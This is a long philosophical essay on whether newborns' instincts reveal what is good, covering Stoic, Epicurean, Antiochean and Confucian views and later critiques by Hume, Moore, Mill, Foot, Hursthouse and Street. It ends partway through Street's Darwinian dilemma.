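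In Letter 124 Seneca concludes from this that what a creature has from nature at birth is only the beginning of the good. He tells those who credit newborns with the highest good that they "put the treetop in the place of the root" (translation from the website Roman Letters). An infant, he argues, is no more capable of the good itself than a tree is, because the human good requires perfected reason. He compares the infant to wheat, which does not have its good while it is still a milky shoot.

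This is a considerably more modest position than the simple cradle argument. Seneca thinks that what newborns pursue accords with nature and is worth having, but that someone who wants to know what is good must look at what newborns grow into. This makes the Stoic view easier to defend. Pointing out that babies are selfish or greedy doesn't refute it, because the Stoics never told adults to want what babies want.

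It also gives the infant a much smaller role in the argument. A farmer knows when wheat is ripe, but people develop in many different ways, and the argument needs a standard for which of them counts as maturity. Seneca's standard is the perfection of reason. *Seneca Epistulae ad Lucilium CXXIV*, a commentary on the letter, remarks that he offers no argument for the claim that reason brings the good with it, and that he is explaining the Stoic position to a reader already inclined to accept it. An Epicurean could agree that people develop reason but regard it as a means to a pleasant life. The Stoics answered with their physics, in which a rational and providential nature governs the world and gave us reason as a "more perfect" form of management. But that makes the conclusion depend on their physics rather than on the newborn's instincts, which show only where development starts.

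### Parents, children and strangers

Stoic virtue includes justice toward everyone, and an animal's attachment to itself seems a poor source for that. Cato therefore introduces another natural attachment, parents' love for their children, and says that human society originates in it. He argues that the structure of the body shows nature intended us to have offspring, and that it would be inconsistent for nature to intend this without providing for anyone to love them. Animals, too, work hard to bear and rear their young. The same impulse gives rise to a bond between all human beings, so the fact that someone is human is reason enough not to regard them as a stranger.

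Cato adds examples of animals cooperating. Ants, bees and storks do things for the sake of others, and a small crab lives inside the shell of a large mussel and was thought to warn it of danger. He then says that the universe is a kind of city shared by gods and men, and that we should each put the common advantage before our own.

Epicurus denied that parental love is natural, and he explained justice as a kind of contract that doesn't depend on natural affection between people. In *Demetrius of Laconia and the Debate Between the Stoics and the Epicureans*, McConnell (2017) argues that the Stoics had to refute this denial because their account of justice depended on the bond between parent and child. He finds two Epicurean arguments in the sources. One is that parental love is a product of culture and arose only after people began living together. The other is that parents choose whether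 to love a child by weighing the pleasures it will bring against the pains. McConnell suggests that the arguments are compatible if a parent's immediate affection comes from culture but the formal acceptance of a newborn into the family is a decision.

Cicero attacked the Epicurean view in a letter to his friend Atticus, an Epicurean with a small daughter. Atticus admitted that he loved her by nature and not because he had calculated the pleasure she would give him. Cicero also argued that political communities could not exist unless parental love were natural. Atticus's example is good evidence against the claim that parental love comes from calculation, but not against the claim that it comes from culture. He may have acquired the feeling by growing up in Rome, even if he did not choose it. The argument from political communities shows at most that they need parents to love their children,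 and custom might be enough to ensure that.

Demetrius of Laconia, an Epicurean of about 150 to 75 BC, proposed a test for whether something is natural. As McConnell reconstructs his damaged text, Demetrius held that whatever happens by nature happens by necessity, and that we can recognise necessity by trying to resist it. If we try to resist something and cannot, it is natural. Parental love fails this test, presumably because parents can and sometimes do withhold it. But the test is too strict. People can refuse food for days, yet their hunger is still natural. A parent who gives up a child may also go on loving it, so his ability to resist acting on the feeling does not show that he could resist having it.

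The Stoics were probably right that parental love is natural. Many animals look after their young without being taught to, and culture cannot explain that. But it is adults who feel this love, so nobody could discover it by watching a newborn. It is also partial. Cato says that bulls have an instinct to defend their calves against lions, and that men such as Hercules have a similar impulse to protect the human race, but the bull is defending its own calves. Something else has to turn attachment to a few creatures into concern for all of humanity, and the Stoics again relied on reason to do it.

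### What happened to the body?

In the fourth book of *On Ends*, Cicero replies to Cato. His main objection is that the Stoics begin with a creature that cares for the whole of itself, yet conclude that virtue alone is good and that health makes no difference to whether a life is happy. Cicero points out that human beings consist of mind and body, and argues that our first natural desire requires us to love both. He concludes that the highest good ought to include as many as possible of the things that accord with nature, especially the most important ones. In the Monadnock Valley Press translation, he asks how wisdom can suddenly abandon what nature recommended. He adds that even a creature that was nothing but mind would want to be healthy and free from pain.

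Ward bases her two tests for an appeal to nature partly on this exchange. One test is whether the end suits an adult human being, and virtue comes fairly close to passing it, since Cicero himself values virtue above everything else. Virtue does worse on the other test, which is whether the end connects plausibly with the newborn's inclination. The infant tries to preserve all of itself, while the Stoic adult counts only the preservation of reason and virtue as good. Ward notes that the Stoics could remove the conflict by saying from the start that animals try to preserve the best part of themselves. But it is hard to see how anyone could observe that in a baby. She also thinks Cicero is unfair to the Stoics, because he has just heard Cato describe the development that is supposed to provide the connection, and he does not discuss it properly.

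A Stoic could reply that Stoics do not abandon the body. Cato says that health, sound senses and freedom from pain are "preferred": a wise person has good reason to choose them even though they are not goods. He criticises Aristo for treating everything except virtue as indifferent, because wisdom would then have no function. Zeno, who founded the school, compared virtue to a king and the preferred things to court officials, who rank high but below the king.

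Cato also describes an archer for whom hitting the target is something to choose, but whose ultimate end is to do everything he can to hit it. In the same way, a wise person takes sensible care of his health, and if he falls ill anyway, he has still done what matters most. This explains how someone can take health seriously without making his happiness depend on it. It is less clear why the archer should aim at the target if hitting it does him no good. Cicero thought the Stoics were calling health good under another name, and the archer example does not answer that objection.

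The most direct reply uses Seneca's point that the self changes. An adult who cares above all about his reason is still caring for himself, because reason is now what he essentially is. This explains why reason should come to matter to him, but not why nothing else should be good, since he still has a body. When a baby's teeth come in, it does not stop caring about the rest of its mouth. Cato's comparison with the new friend has the same limitation. A man may prefer his new friend to the one who introduced them, but it would be strange for him to stop considering the old friend a friend.

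### Antiochus keeps the body

Antiochus of Ascalon, who claimed to be reviving the original teaching of Plato's Academy, accepted the Stoic starting point and drew the conclusion that Cicero thought it supported. In the fifth book of *On Ends*, Marcus Piso presents Antiochus's view that the human end is to live in accordance with nature in the best condition possible, which includes the goods of both mind and body. Piso argues that because we value ourselves as a whole, we also value our parts for their own sake. The virtues of the mind rank far above the body's goods, but health and strength are still goods.

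Antiochus also admitted more openly how little newborns reveal. In the Monadnock Valley Press translation, Piso says that if each of us could understand his own nature at birth, he would see immediately what the highest good is, but our nature is hidden at first and we come to know it slowly. The earliest desire is only a vague wish to be safe and sound. Animals, too, show their nature as they mature, when ducks begin to swim and oxen to use their horns. Piso sees what he calls the sparks of virtue in young children, who try to raise themselves up and use their hands, and who later enjoy stories, share what they do not need and hate not knowing people's names.

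This is a more natural reading of childhood than the Stoic one, although Piso chooses his examples carefully. He mentions in the same passage that children are delighted when they win and dejected when they lose. He treats this as another sign of future excellence, but it could as easily be the start of vanity. He needs to know already what virtue is to decide which tendencies are its seeds.

Ward thinks Antiochus's version appears to meet both of her tests but fails for a different reason. Piso says virtue is enough for a happy life, but the happiest life also requires bodily and external goods. On his view, a virtuous man under torture is happy, but less happy than a virtuous man at home. Cicero objects that this is inconsistent. If nothing is better than virtue, the virtuous life should already be the happiest, and if health makes the difference between happy and happiest, health must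 matter at least as much as virtue. Ward agrees that this is a serious failure, and adds that the happiest life then depends on things outside a person, which are not present in the newborn.

But Cicero's objection does not follow. Paint can make a sound house better without being as important as the walls. Piso can say that health improves a virtuous life and still hold that no amount of health would compensate for the loss of virtue. He does have to accept that luck affects how well a person's life goes, which the Stoics denied. Many people would find that easier to accept than the Stoic claim that a good man is perfectly happy even under torture.

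### What the theory was meant to prove

Antiochus and the Stoics started from much the same observations but disagreed about the good, so the observations alone could not have settled the question. Modern scholars therefore disagree about what the Stoics expected oikeiosis to prove. Klein describes the main positions.

Max Pohlenz, S. G. Pembroke and Brad Inwood hold that the impulse to self-preservation remains dominant throughout life. On their reading, a person who becomes rational preserves himself as a rational being, and his commitment to virtue derives from this inborn instinct. They take the Stoic appeal to infants seriously, but their reading makes concern for other people hard to explain. Pohlenz tried to extend a person's concern for his own reason to the reason that pervades the universe. Gisela Striker answered that caring about my glass of water does not mean caring about all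 the water in the world. Klein replies that the water in the world is not one continuous thing, whereas the Stoics thought that a single active breath, *pneuma*, ran through everything. Klein's reply makes Pohlenz's idea more intelligible as Stoicism, but it will persuade only someone who accepts Stoic physics.

Striker, Nicholas White and Michael Frede think instead that reason brings a complete change of motive. The mature Stoic stops putting himself first and comes to love the rational order of nature. Frede points out that the ideal Stoic does not even prefer his own survival to another person's. This view fits what the Stoics said about virtue, but it makes it unclear why they insisted that self-preservation comes first. If adults are meant to outgrow the instinct, it is odd evidence for how they should live. Some scholars have concluded that the theory only describes how people become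 virtuous and was never a justification of Stoic ethics.

Klein thinks it was a justification, and that both sides have understood self-preservation too narrowly. Diogenes Laertius says that an animal is attached to its constitution, which Klein takes to mean above all its ruling faculty, the part of the soul that controls perception and action. Preserving that faculty means keeping it working as nature intended, which can involve much more than staying alive. A hen's constitution makes it appropriate for her to run from hawks, and the little crab's makes it appropriate to cooperate with the mussel. An animal can do all this because it perceives itself accurately. A human being does the corresponding thing by understanding himself and his place in the world, which is what the Stoics meant by virtue.

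If Klein is right, the ruling faculty was the object of attachment all along, so Cicero was wrong to complain that the Stoics switched from the whole creature to its reason. Klein's reading also explains why Hierocles and Seneca spend so long on self-perception, which looks like a digression if survival is the point. But it makes the first step harder to observe, because only someone who already accepts Stoic psychology will see a baby feeding or a toddler standing up as preserving a ruling faculty.

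Klein also states the premise that the argument needs to reach a conclusion about the good, which is that what animals and infants first pursue must be the same kind of thing that a fully rational person pursues. He finds this assumption in the Epicureans and the followers of Antiochus as well as the Stoics, and he aims to reconstruct its role without defending it. Someone who rejects it can accept everything the Stoics said about hens, crabs and toddlers and still ask why a rational adult should want what these creatures want, even in a more developed form.

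## Can an instinct be bad in itself, or only corrupted later?

The Epicureans and the Stoics trusted newborns because nothing had yet corrupted them. Critics of this cradle argument raise two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that life can spoil a good instinct, and the second is that an instinct can be bad from the start. If life spoils instincts that began well, newborns are still the best evidence of what is good, and the difficulty is to observe them early enough. Observing them earlier does not help if some instincts are bad from the start.

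### How the Stoics thought children go wrong

The Stoics had to explain why, on their view, almost everyone is bad. They held that only virtue is good and that a single wrong judgement shows a person to lack it. According to *Why Human Beings Become Bad* (Brouwer, 2020), they may have allowed one exception, Socrates, and then only near the end of his life. Yet they denied that anyone is born bad, and they believed that a good and rational nature governs the world and gives each person the beginnings of virtue. They also would not blame badness on a rival cosmic force, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles had blamed Strife, or on irrational parts of the soul, as Plato had.

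Diogenes Laertius preserves the Stoics' explanation in one sentence. A rational animal is perverted by the persuasiveness of external things and by the talk of the people around it, since the starting points that nature provides are unperverted. The Greek word for this perversion, *diastrophē*, means a twisting. Brouwer warns that some translators soften the sentence to "when a rational being is perverted", although the Greek states outright that it happens. Galen, a physician of the second century AD, attributes the same two causes to Chrysippus. The fullest account comes from Calcidius, a Platonist who wrote around AD 400, long after the Stoic school had died out. He calls the doctrine "double perversion". His outline is probably early, because Galen and Diogenes Laertius agree with it, but some of his details may not be.

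Calcidius begins with the persuasiveness of things. Birth hurts, he says, because the baby passes from a warm, moist place into cold, dry air. The midwife then bathes the baby in warm water, which imitates the womb, and the baby relaxes with pleasure. From the pain and the relief it forms "a kind of natural opinion" that everything pleasant is good and everything painful bad. Calcidius treats this opinion as the child's first mistake, whereas some Epicureans had used the newborn's cry in the cold air as evidence that pleasure is naturally worth choosing.

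On Brouwer's reconstruction, the baby is acting on its impulse to preserve itself, which the Stoics considered sound. It needs the warmth to survive. But pleasure accompanies the warmth, and the baby mistakenly believes that pleasure was what it was after.

The mistake lasts into adult life. People who think pleasure is good become devoted to wealth, because it buys pleasure. They naturally want honour, which is evidence of virtue, but settle for popularity, which resembles honour. They notice that a happy man lives as he pleases and suppose that anyone who lives as he pleases is happy.

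The other cause is *katēchēsis*, or instruction by word of mouth. In Calcidius's account, mothers and nurses whisper to children about the importance of money and popularity, and frighten them with stories of bogeymen to make them behave. Poets, painters and sculptors add to the damage. Chrysippus's own example, which Galen preserves, is hearing most people praise an Olympic victory or the erection of a statue. Epicureans classed the desire for much the same sort of thing as empty. Very careful parents might protect a child from bad talk, but they could not keep it from experiencing warmth and food.

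Scholars disagree about how early the persuasiveness of things begins to mislead people. Brouwer thinks that, for the Stoics, human beings go wrong almost immediately after birth, because a newborn already has tiny sparks of reason and uses them to misread its impressions. *The Stoic explanation of the origin of vice* places the mistake at the point when human beings become rational, when everyone, including any future sage, immediately forms false beliefs about good and bad. Ancient sources say that reason is complete at the age of seven or fourteen. Boeri (2020), in *Galen and the Stoic ‘Double Perversion’ Theory*, gives a reason to prefer a later date. The Stoics compared the newborn's mind to a sheet of paper ready for writing, and a mind with no concepts of good and bad cannot yet have perverted ones.

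The later date for corruption fits Stoic psychology better. A baby may learn to expect comfort from warm water, but it needs much more than that to hold an opinion about everything pleasant. Perhaps Calcidius is describing the experience from which the opinion eventually grows. The date matters for the cradle argument because it determines how long an observer can see an uncorrupted human being. Brouwer's dating allows perhaps a few minutes, while the later one allows years, though the nurses' talk may influence the child during that time.

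### Where did the first corruption come from?

Posidonius, a Stoic who lived from about 135 to 51 BC, argued against Chrysippus that if corruption affects every human being, even those raised by careful parents, it looks very much like a fault in human nature. Most of the evidence for his criticism comes from Galen, who agreed with it.

If children are attached from the start only to what is good, nothing inside them should draw them toward vice, so vice must come from outside. Bad company cannot be the whole explanation, because the first people to mislead a child must have gone wrong with nobody to mislead them. Good company does not seem to prevent vice either. Boeri reports that Chrysippus admitted that a child who had never seen or heard an example of vice would not necessarily take up philosophy. Galen observed that children chase pleasure and avoid pain without instruction, and that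 they get angry and kick. When one child beats another, he says, some children join in instead of helping the victim. He saw similar behaviour in quails and roosters, which have no nurses to corrupt them.

Chrysippus could still appeal to the persuasiveness of things, so Galen asks why pleasure should persuade a child that it is good. A magnet attracts iron but not wood partly because of something in the iron. Similarly, pleasure could mislead a child only if something in the child responded to it.

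According to Galen, Posidonius held that the soul has an animal side as well as a rational one, and that the animal side has natural goals of its own, pleasure and victory over others. Galen also reports him as saying that we have a seed of vice within us. In the longer translation given in Logos' *Vice, Virtue, and a Double Tree Trunk*, Posidonius concludes that we need to seek out people who will prune the vice growing in us more than we need to avoid the wicked.

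This changes what parents have to do. On Chrysippus's view, a child needs protection from false opinions and help in examining its own. Posidonius thought that the rational side of the soul needs this teaching but that the animal side cannot use it. *Posidonius on the Irrational Forces in Emotion Galen's Report* describes the training he recommended for the animal side, which relied on habit and included music. Dull and timid children were to hear sturdy rhythms, and wild ones the opposite. By about fourteen, reason should be strong enough to take control.

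Galen wanted to show that Posidonius had sided with Plato against Chrysippus, and some scholars think he exaggerated or invented the disagreement. Harriman (2022), in *Posidonius' Two Systems*, answers that there is independent evidence from the Christian writer Clement, who reports that Posidonius defined the goal of life partly as never being led by the irrational part of the soul. Ronchini (2025), in *Posidonius and the Seed of Evil*, also argues that the refutation Galen gives is Posidonius's own, because its arguments fit Posidonius's beliefs better than Galen's. The historical question is still open, but the objection is just as strong if Galen thought of it himself.

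One remark in Galen's report applies more to the Epicureans than to Chrysippus. In a passage Harriman quotes, Galen says that some people see that pleasure and power are natural goals of the soul's irrational powers and wrongly conclude that these are natural goals without qualification. A part of a creature can have a goal that the whole creature should not adopt. Anyone who accepts this can agree with every Epicurean observation of newborns and still reject the Epicurean conclusion.

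Boeri defends Chrysippus by using Galen's concession that children, as they mature, come to have a natural affinity for what is noble. If that affinity is natural, Boeri argues, an inclination to the good belongs to human nature. The Stoics meant that people have an innate capacity to develop right reason, not that newborns know what virtue is.

This is a fair defence of the claim that goodness is natural, but it doesn't answer Galen's question about where vice comes from. If an inclination can appear at fourteen and still be natural, then anger, which appears much earlier and is also untaught, seems to have at least as good a claim to being natural. Boeri's Stoic then has two natural inclinations and needs a reason to rank one above the other. He is also no longer relying on infants, since the evidence for the better inclination now comes from older children.

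Chrysippus could have answered more directly that a sound drive can lead to a false belief without any seed of vice. A child who has met only friendly dogs may conclude that all dogs are friendly. The child is wrong but has not reasoned wickedly, and any other child with the same experience might conclude the same. Likewise, nearly everything that benefits a baby also feels pleasant, so a baby that begins to generalise will probably mistake the pleasure for the benefit. This explains why children with excellent parents make the mistake, and why no first corrupter is necessary.

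This explanation does not account for everything Galen saw. A child who joins in a beating has not obviously confused two things that usually go together. The Stoics held that anger is a mistaken judgement, but Galen pointed out that small children have not yet developed the reason they would need to judge. The explanation also makes it hard to see why a provident nature would arrange a child's first experiences so that almost everyone learns the wrong lesson from them.

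### The stick that grew crooked

The Stoics and Posidonius disagreed about whether human beings are entirely sound at birth. Cicero raises a more general difficulty in the second book of *On Ends*, where he replies to Torquatus by denying that animals can judge what is good. He says they can be wrong even though nobody has corrupted them, just as one stick is crooked because someone bent it and another because it grew that way.

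The comparison works because "bent" describes a stick's history and "crooked" describes its shape. Learning that nobody bent a stick rules out one explanation for a crooked shape, but doesn't show that the stick is straight. Similarly, no observation of newborns' innocence will support the premise that whatever nature supplies is sound, so that premise remains in dispute.

Being untaught might still be evidence that a drive is sound. If most bad drives are bad because people corrupted them, then a drive that nobody has influenced is probably sound. But to know that most untaught drives are sound, somebody must have judged many of them by an independent standard, which the original argument also needed.

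The cuckoo illustrates Cicero's point. A common cuckoo hatches in another bird's nest and, while still blind and naked, pushes the other eggs out. Neither bad company nor false opinions could have corrupted its instinct. The behaviour even benefits the cuckoo, which then gets all the food. But if a human infant tried to get rid of its siblings, no one would take that as evidence of what is worth wanting.

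Cicero does not apply the stick comparison to his own view. He goes on to say that every animal loves itself and all its parts from birth, and treats this self-love as the proper starting point for ethics. But self-love is as untaught as the pursuit of pleasure, so it could equally be bad by nature. The Stoics had an answer, since they thought a provident nature gives each kind of animal the impulses it should have. The Epicureans could not use that answer, and escape the objection only on a reading like O'Keefe's, which leaves no standard by which to judge an instinct bad.

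### Sprouts and timber

The early Confucian philosophers Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about human nature in similar terms. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, thought that people are born with the beginnings of goodness. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted the parents' favour or a good name among the neighbours, or because they disliked the child's cry.

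The onlooker in this example need not be young. The Greeks relied on infancy, but Mencius relies on suddenness, because someone who has no time to think has no time to calculate an advantage. This avoids having to guess what a newborn feels, but it does not guarantee innocence, since upbringing and training can shape immediate reactions too, as when a soldier who has trained for years acts without thinking. Mencius claims only that everyone would feel compassion, not that everyone would run to the well.

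He calls this compassion the sprout of benevolence, shame the sprout of righteousness, deference the sprout of propriety, and the sense of right and wrong the sprout of wisdom. A sprout needs the right conditions to grow, so he can explain why people with good natures behave badly. His example is Ox Mountain, which was once covered with fine trees but stood near a large city, and people cut them down. Rain and dew brought up new shoots, but cattle and sheep grazed on them until the mountain was bare, and visitors supposed that it had never had any timber. Similarly, he says, someone who sees only a brutal adult may suppose that the adult never had any good in him.

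Mencius compares upbringing to growing plants. Parents and rulers should provide good conditions and prevent damage, but they cannot force growth. He tells of a farmer who pulled on his seedlings to help them grow and killed them. Mencius also explains how a person in good conditions can still go wrong. The eyes and ears do not think, he says, so things lead them astray, whereas the heart can think but has to be used. This explanation is close to the first Stoic cause, because it attributes error to the power of external things to mislead and not to a seed of vice in the soul.

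Mencius compares our innate goodness to the trees that grew on Ox Mountain before people cut them down. But the mountain will support thistles as readily as trees, so he has to explain why the trees are its real nature. He came close to admitting this difficulty in a passage which says that the mouth's desire for flavours and the body's desire for rest belong to our nature, but that a gentleman does not call them "nature". Since these desires are inborn too, he must have some other reason for choosing which inborn tendencies to call our nature.

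Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, argued that human nature is bad and that goodness comes from deliberate effort. People are born with envy, a love of profit and the desires of the eyes and ears, and if they simply follow these, they end up fighting and robbing one another. A child therefore won't become good without teachers, models and ritual, which Xunzi compares to steaming and pressing crooked wood straight or sharpening blunt metal on a grindstone. He thought Mencius had failed to distinguish what people have by nature from what they acquire through effort. People can see and hear without study, but they have to learn to behave well. In his view, a hungry son who lets his father eat first is acting against his natural inclination.

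Xunzi faces the reverse of the question Posidonius put to Chrysippus, since it is hard to see where the first good teacher came from if everyone's nature is bad. Xunzi answers that the ancient sages had the same nature as everyone else but worked out ritual and standards of right through long thought and practice, as a potter learns to make pots. He adds that any man in the street could become a sage, because everyone can understand what is right and put it into practice. His view therefore also requires something sound at birth, though only this ability and not yet a desire to be good.

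Mencius and Xunzi differ more in their slogans than in what they observed. Mencius knew that people have greedy appetites, and Xunzi says in his discussion of mourning that all creatures with blood and breath love their own kind. They disagree partly because Mencius uses "nature" for what a creature grows into when nothing harms it, while Xunzi uses it for what exists before any deliberate effort. They also have different standards of goodness. Xunzi uses "good" to mean orderly and peaceful, and "bad" to mean dangerous and chaotic. By his standard, one person's desire for food is harmless when food is plentiful, but becomes bad when many people share that desire and nothing limits it.

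His timber also shows how much the word "crooked" depends on what the wood is for. In another chapter he describes a piece of wood as straight as a plumb line, which a craftsman steams and bends into a wheel. A wheel needs a curved rim, so whether the steam corrected the wood or ruined it depends on what the wood was supposed to become.

### What would count as crooked?

Anyone who calls a drive corrupt, or bad from the start, is judging it by a standard. That standard must be either another drive or something other than a drive, and either is a problem for the cradle argument.

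Suppose we judge one drive by another. Compassion counts against joining in a beating, and anger counts in favour of it. If both are untaught, we can't choose between them on that basis. Posidonius ranks reason's attachment to the good above the animal side's attachment to pleasure, and Mencius ranks the sprouts above the appetites, but neither found his ranking in a newborn. A standard that isn't itself a drive can settle such conflicts, but then we are relying on that standard, rather than on the newborn, to decide which of the newborn's drives to trust.

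Agreement between individuals can help a defender of the cradle argument pick out damaged drives without answering every question about what is good. Nearly all newborns feed when they are hungry, so one that refuses food is probably ill. But this comparison only works if the population is healthy, which agreement cannot show. The Stoics, for example, believed that almost every adult shared the same false opinions. Agreement also gives no clear standard when individuals differ. Some of Galen's children join in the beating, and counting them would be a strange way to decide whether they are the corrupt ones.

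Persistence after reflection is a more demanding test. It counts a drive as sound if the person who has it would still endorse it after learning the relevant facts and thinking calmly. The endorsement must persist, not just the drive, because a passenger's fear of flying can survive any amount of reflection without the passenger thinking the fear is right. The Stoic Epictetus, whom Boeri cites, gave similar advice. He taught that people cannot prevent impressions from arising, but that adults can examine them before accepting them. The test works well on desires that rest on false beliefs, such as a craving for popularity in someone who mistakes it for honour.

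Newborns, however, cannot reflect, so adults have to do it for them, and the adults' own judgement may be corrupt. The adults Calcidius describes have thought about pleasure and wealth for years and have only become more confident in their mistake. Reflection also requires a standard for judging drives. If a person rejects his envy because he cares more about his friends, he has used one drive to judge another and still has to explain why his care for his friends should win. If he rejects it because envy is unjust, he has used a standard that is not a drive.

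The creature's flourishing is the most promising of the three tests, because observers can partly measure it without asking what the creature wants, as when they judge the taste for sweetness by its effects on teeth and body weight. It is also the only one that can expose a fault that the whole species shares and that survives reflection, so it makes sense of Cicero's claim that an animal nobody has corrupted might still be wrong.

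The ancient schools could have agreed about most of what flourishing involves for a baby in its first weeks. An Epicurean, a Stoic and Antiochus would all have fed a hungry infant. They would disagree about what an older child's life should be for. If a boy gives up his comfort to keep a promise, the Stoic says he is flourishing, the Epicurean asks whether he will be glad of it later, and Antiochus counts the loss of comfort as real but small. Each uses his own account of the good to decide which of the boy's inclinations have gone wrong, so none can then offer the sound inclinations as proof of that account.

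Judging an instinct by whether it helps the creature flourish also leaves out harm to others. A young cuckoo does very well by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, and so might a ruthless child in a society that rewarded ruthlessness. Xunzi would call the instinct bad because of what it does to everyone else. The Stoics would say that a ruthless person cannot really be flourishing, because flourishing requires justice. Xunzi treats concern for others as a standard separate from the creature's own good, while the Stoics treat it as part of that good, but neither could have learned from the ruthless child's drives that other people matter.

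## Does the fact that a desire is natural give a reason to act on it?

Even if an observer could show that a newborn's drive was entirely uncorrupted, that would only be a fact about the newborn, whereas the cradle argument concludes with a claim about what is good, and so about what people have reason to pursue. David Hume, G. E. Moore and John Stuart Mill give different grounds for doubting the inference from natural drives to what is good.

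### From "is" to "ought"

Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then move, without warning, to statements about what ought to be. He thought they should explain how the second kind of statement can follow from the first. The shortest version of the cradle argument goes from premises about newborns to a conclusion about what is good without giving such an explanation.

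A defender can make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever an uncorrupted animal seeks is good. But this premise itself joins an "is" to an "ought", and watching more newborns will not support it. Hume's point is only that anyone who relies on such a premise has to argue for it. He still thought desires were relevant to morality, since he traced moral judgements to human feeling.

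The defender might try to make the premise true by definition, taking "good" to mean "pursued for its own sake". Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains a test for such definitions. If this one were correct, asking whether something pursued for its own sake is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question is sensible, and people who agree about what infants pursue can still disagree about whether it is good. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same as any natural property.

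That conclusion goes too far, because Moore's open question shows only that "good" and "pursued for its own sake" differ in meaning. The two terms could still refer to the same property, just as people could sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists discovered that it was. On O'Keefe's reading, Epicurus could offer his account as a theory of what goodness is rather than what "good" means, though he would then have to defend that theory.

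Mill denies that a desire's being natural gives a reason to act on it. In *On Nature*, published posthumously in 1874, he distinguishes two meanings of "nature". It can mean everything that happens, together with its causes. In that sense nobody can fail to follow nature, since a man who drinks himself to death obeys natural laws as fully as one who stays sober. It can also mean whatever happens without human intervention. Mill argues that following nature in this second sense is irrational, because people act in order to change and improve the natural course of things. He also thinks it is immoral, because natural events cause, every day, nearly all the harms for which his contemporaries hanged or imprisoned one another, including death.

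A Stoic could reply that he recommended only starting from the impulses nature gives to animals, not imitating natural events such as floods. But Mill argues later in the essay that nearly every respectable human quality comes from overcoming instinct. He gives cleanliness as an example, since children seem to be fond of dirt. He exaggerates, because compassion and parental love owe a good deal to instinct. His argument doesn't need so strong a claim, though, since one bad untaught drive is enough to refute the premise that whatever an uncorrupted animal seeks is good.

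Mill himself argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore objected that "desirable" means "worth desiring", whereas "visible" means only "able to be seen". But Mill called desire evidence, and evidence can be weaker than proof. This suggests a more modest premise for the cradle argument, that a basic desire counts in favour of its object without guaranteeing that the object is good. Two modern theories of value would explain why a basic desire might count in this way.

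### If value depends on what creatures want

According to the first theory, nothing would matter if no creature wanted anything. On Ralph Barton Perry's version, as O'Keefe describes it, a thing is good when creatures like it and seek it as an end, and bad when they dislike and avoid it. Such a theory explains why people care about what is good. If goodness had no connection with anyone's desires, someone could learn that a thing was good and reasonably ask what that had to do with him. The theory also answers Hume by explaining how facts about desires bear on what is worth pursuing.

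Perry's theory is harder to accept for a drive that nobody endorses. Suppose that hostility to outsiders is innate, as infants' early preference for their own group might suggest, and that everyone who notices it in himself wishes it would go away. On Perry's theory, a hostile man's wish to drive a stranger off still makes doing so good to some degree. The stranger's fear and the man's other desires may well outweigh that wish, but many people would say it should not count at all.

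Peter Railton's account deals with this better. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, summarises it as the view that a person's own good is what he would desire to desire if he were fully informed. On this view, a man who would want to be rid of his hostility if he knew all the facts gains nothing by satisfying it. But another man with the same information might be glad of his hostility, and Railton's account would then make satisfying it part of his good. Railton offers it only as an account of what is good for a person, so it leaves open whether the man acts rightly. Anyone who claims that he has no reason at all to harm strangers needs a further argument.

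Railton's change also makes it irrelevant whether the desire is innate. On this theory, a desire gives a reason because somebody has it and would stand by it. If a woman acquired a desire to play the cello at thirty, and with full information she would want to have that desire, then playing is part of her good. Her innate liking for sugar gets no extra weight from being older. Watching infants can still help to identify desires that people have trouble recognising in themselves, which is how O'Keefe thinks Epicurus used it.

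### If a creature should live as its kind lives

Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse defend the idea of a natural standard better than the ancient schools did. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot begins with plants and animals. Deer escape from predators by running, so a slow deer is defective as a deer. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective too. These judgements depend on how the species lives, not on the observer's preferences. Foot thinks judgements of human character have the same form. Humans cannot live well unless they can rely on one another's promises, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him.

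In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Hursthouse says that a social animal is good if its parts, actions and desires serve four ends: its own survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group.

This approach avoids much of Mill's criticism because it does not treat every innate impulse as sound. It can also explain why a drive may be good in one species and bad in another. A young cuckoo that pushes its foster parents' eggs out of the nest is doing what a healthy cuckoo does, but a human child with such an urge would be defective.

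Hostility to outsiders is a harder case. In a world of small groups competing for food, it might help people survive and hold their group together, and so serve at least two of Hursthouse's four ends. If it does, it resembles the wolf's cooperation with its pack, and a person without it seems defective. Foot could answer that human beings also need justice, and that hostility ruins the trade and trust that could benefit strangers. In many circumstances she would be right. But her answer depends on how much hostility harms the people who feel it, and most people who reject hostility would do so even if their own group benefited from it.

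Hursthouse also thinks that the characteristic human way of living is a rational one, in which people do what they can correctly see that they have reason to do. They can therefore reject hostility however common it is. This is the right result, but it now depends on reason, and much less on the facts about how human beings have lived. John McDowell illustrates the problem with a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can still ask why it should join in when it could idle and take a share. If the wolf needs a further reason to join in, then a person who learns that some drive is characteristic of human beings also needs a further reason to act on it.

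### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The ancient writers did not know that natural selection had shaped the drives of newborns. This matters because learning where a belief came from can take away the grounds for holding it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you should no longer trust it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. If the argument succeeds, our values lack justification, though they could still be true.

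Sharon Street's version is directed at realists, who hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. Either this influence had no relation to the realist's independent truths, or it had some relation to them.
3. If it had none, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
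4. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists cannot account for the origin of our values, and we should reject realism.

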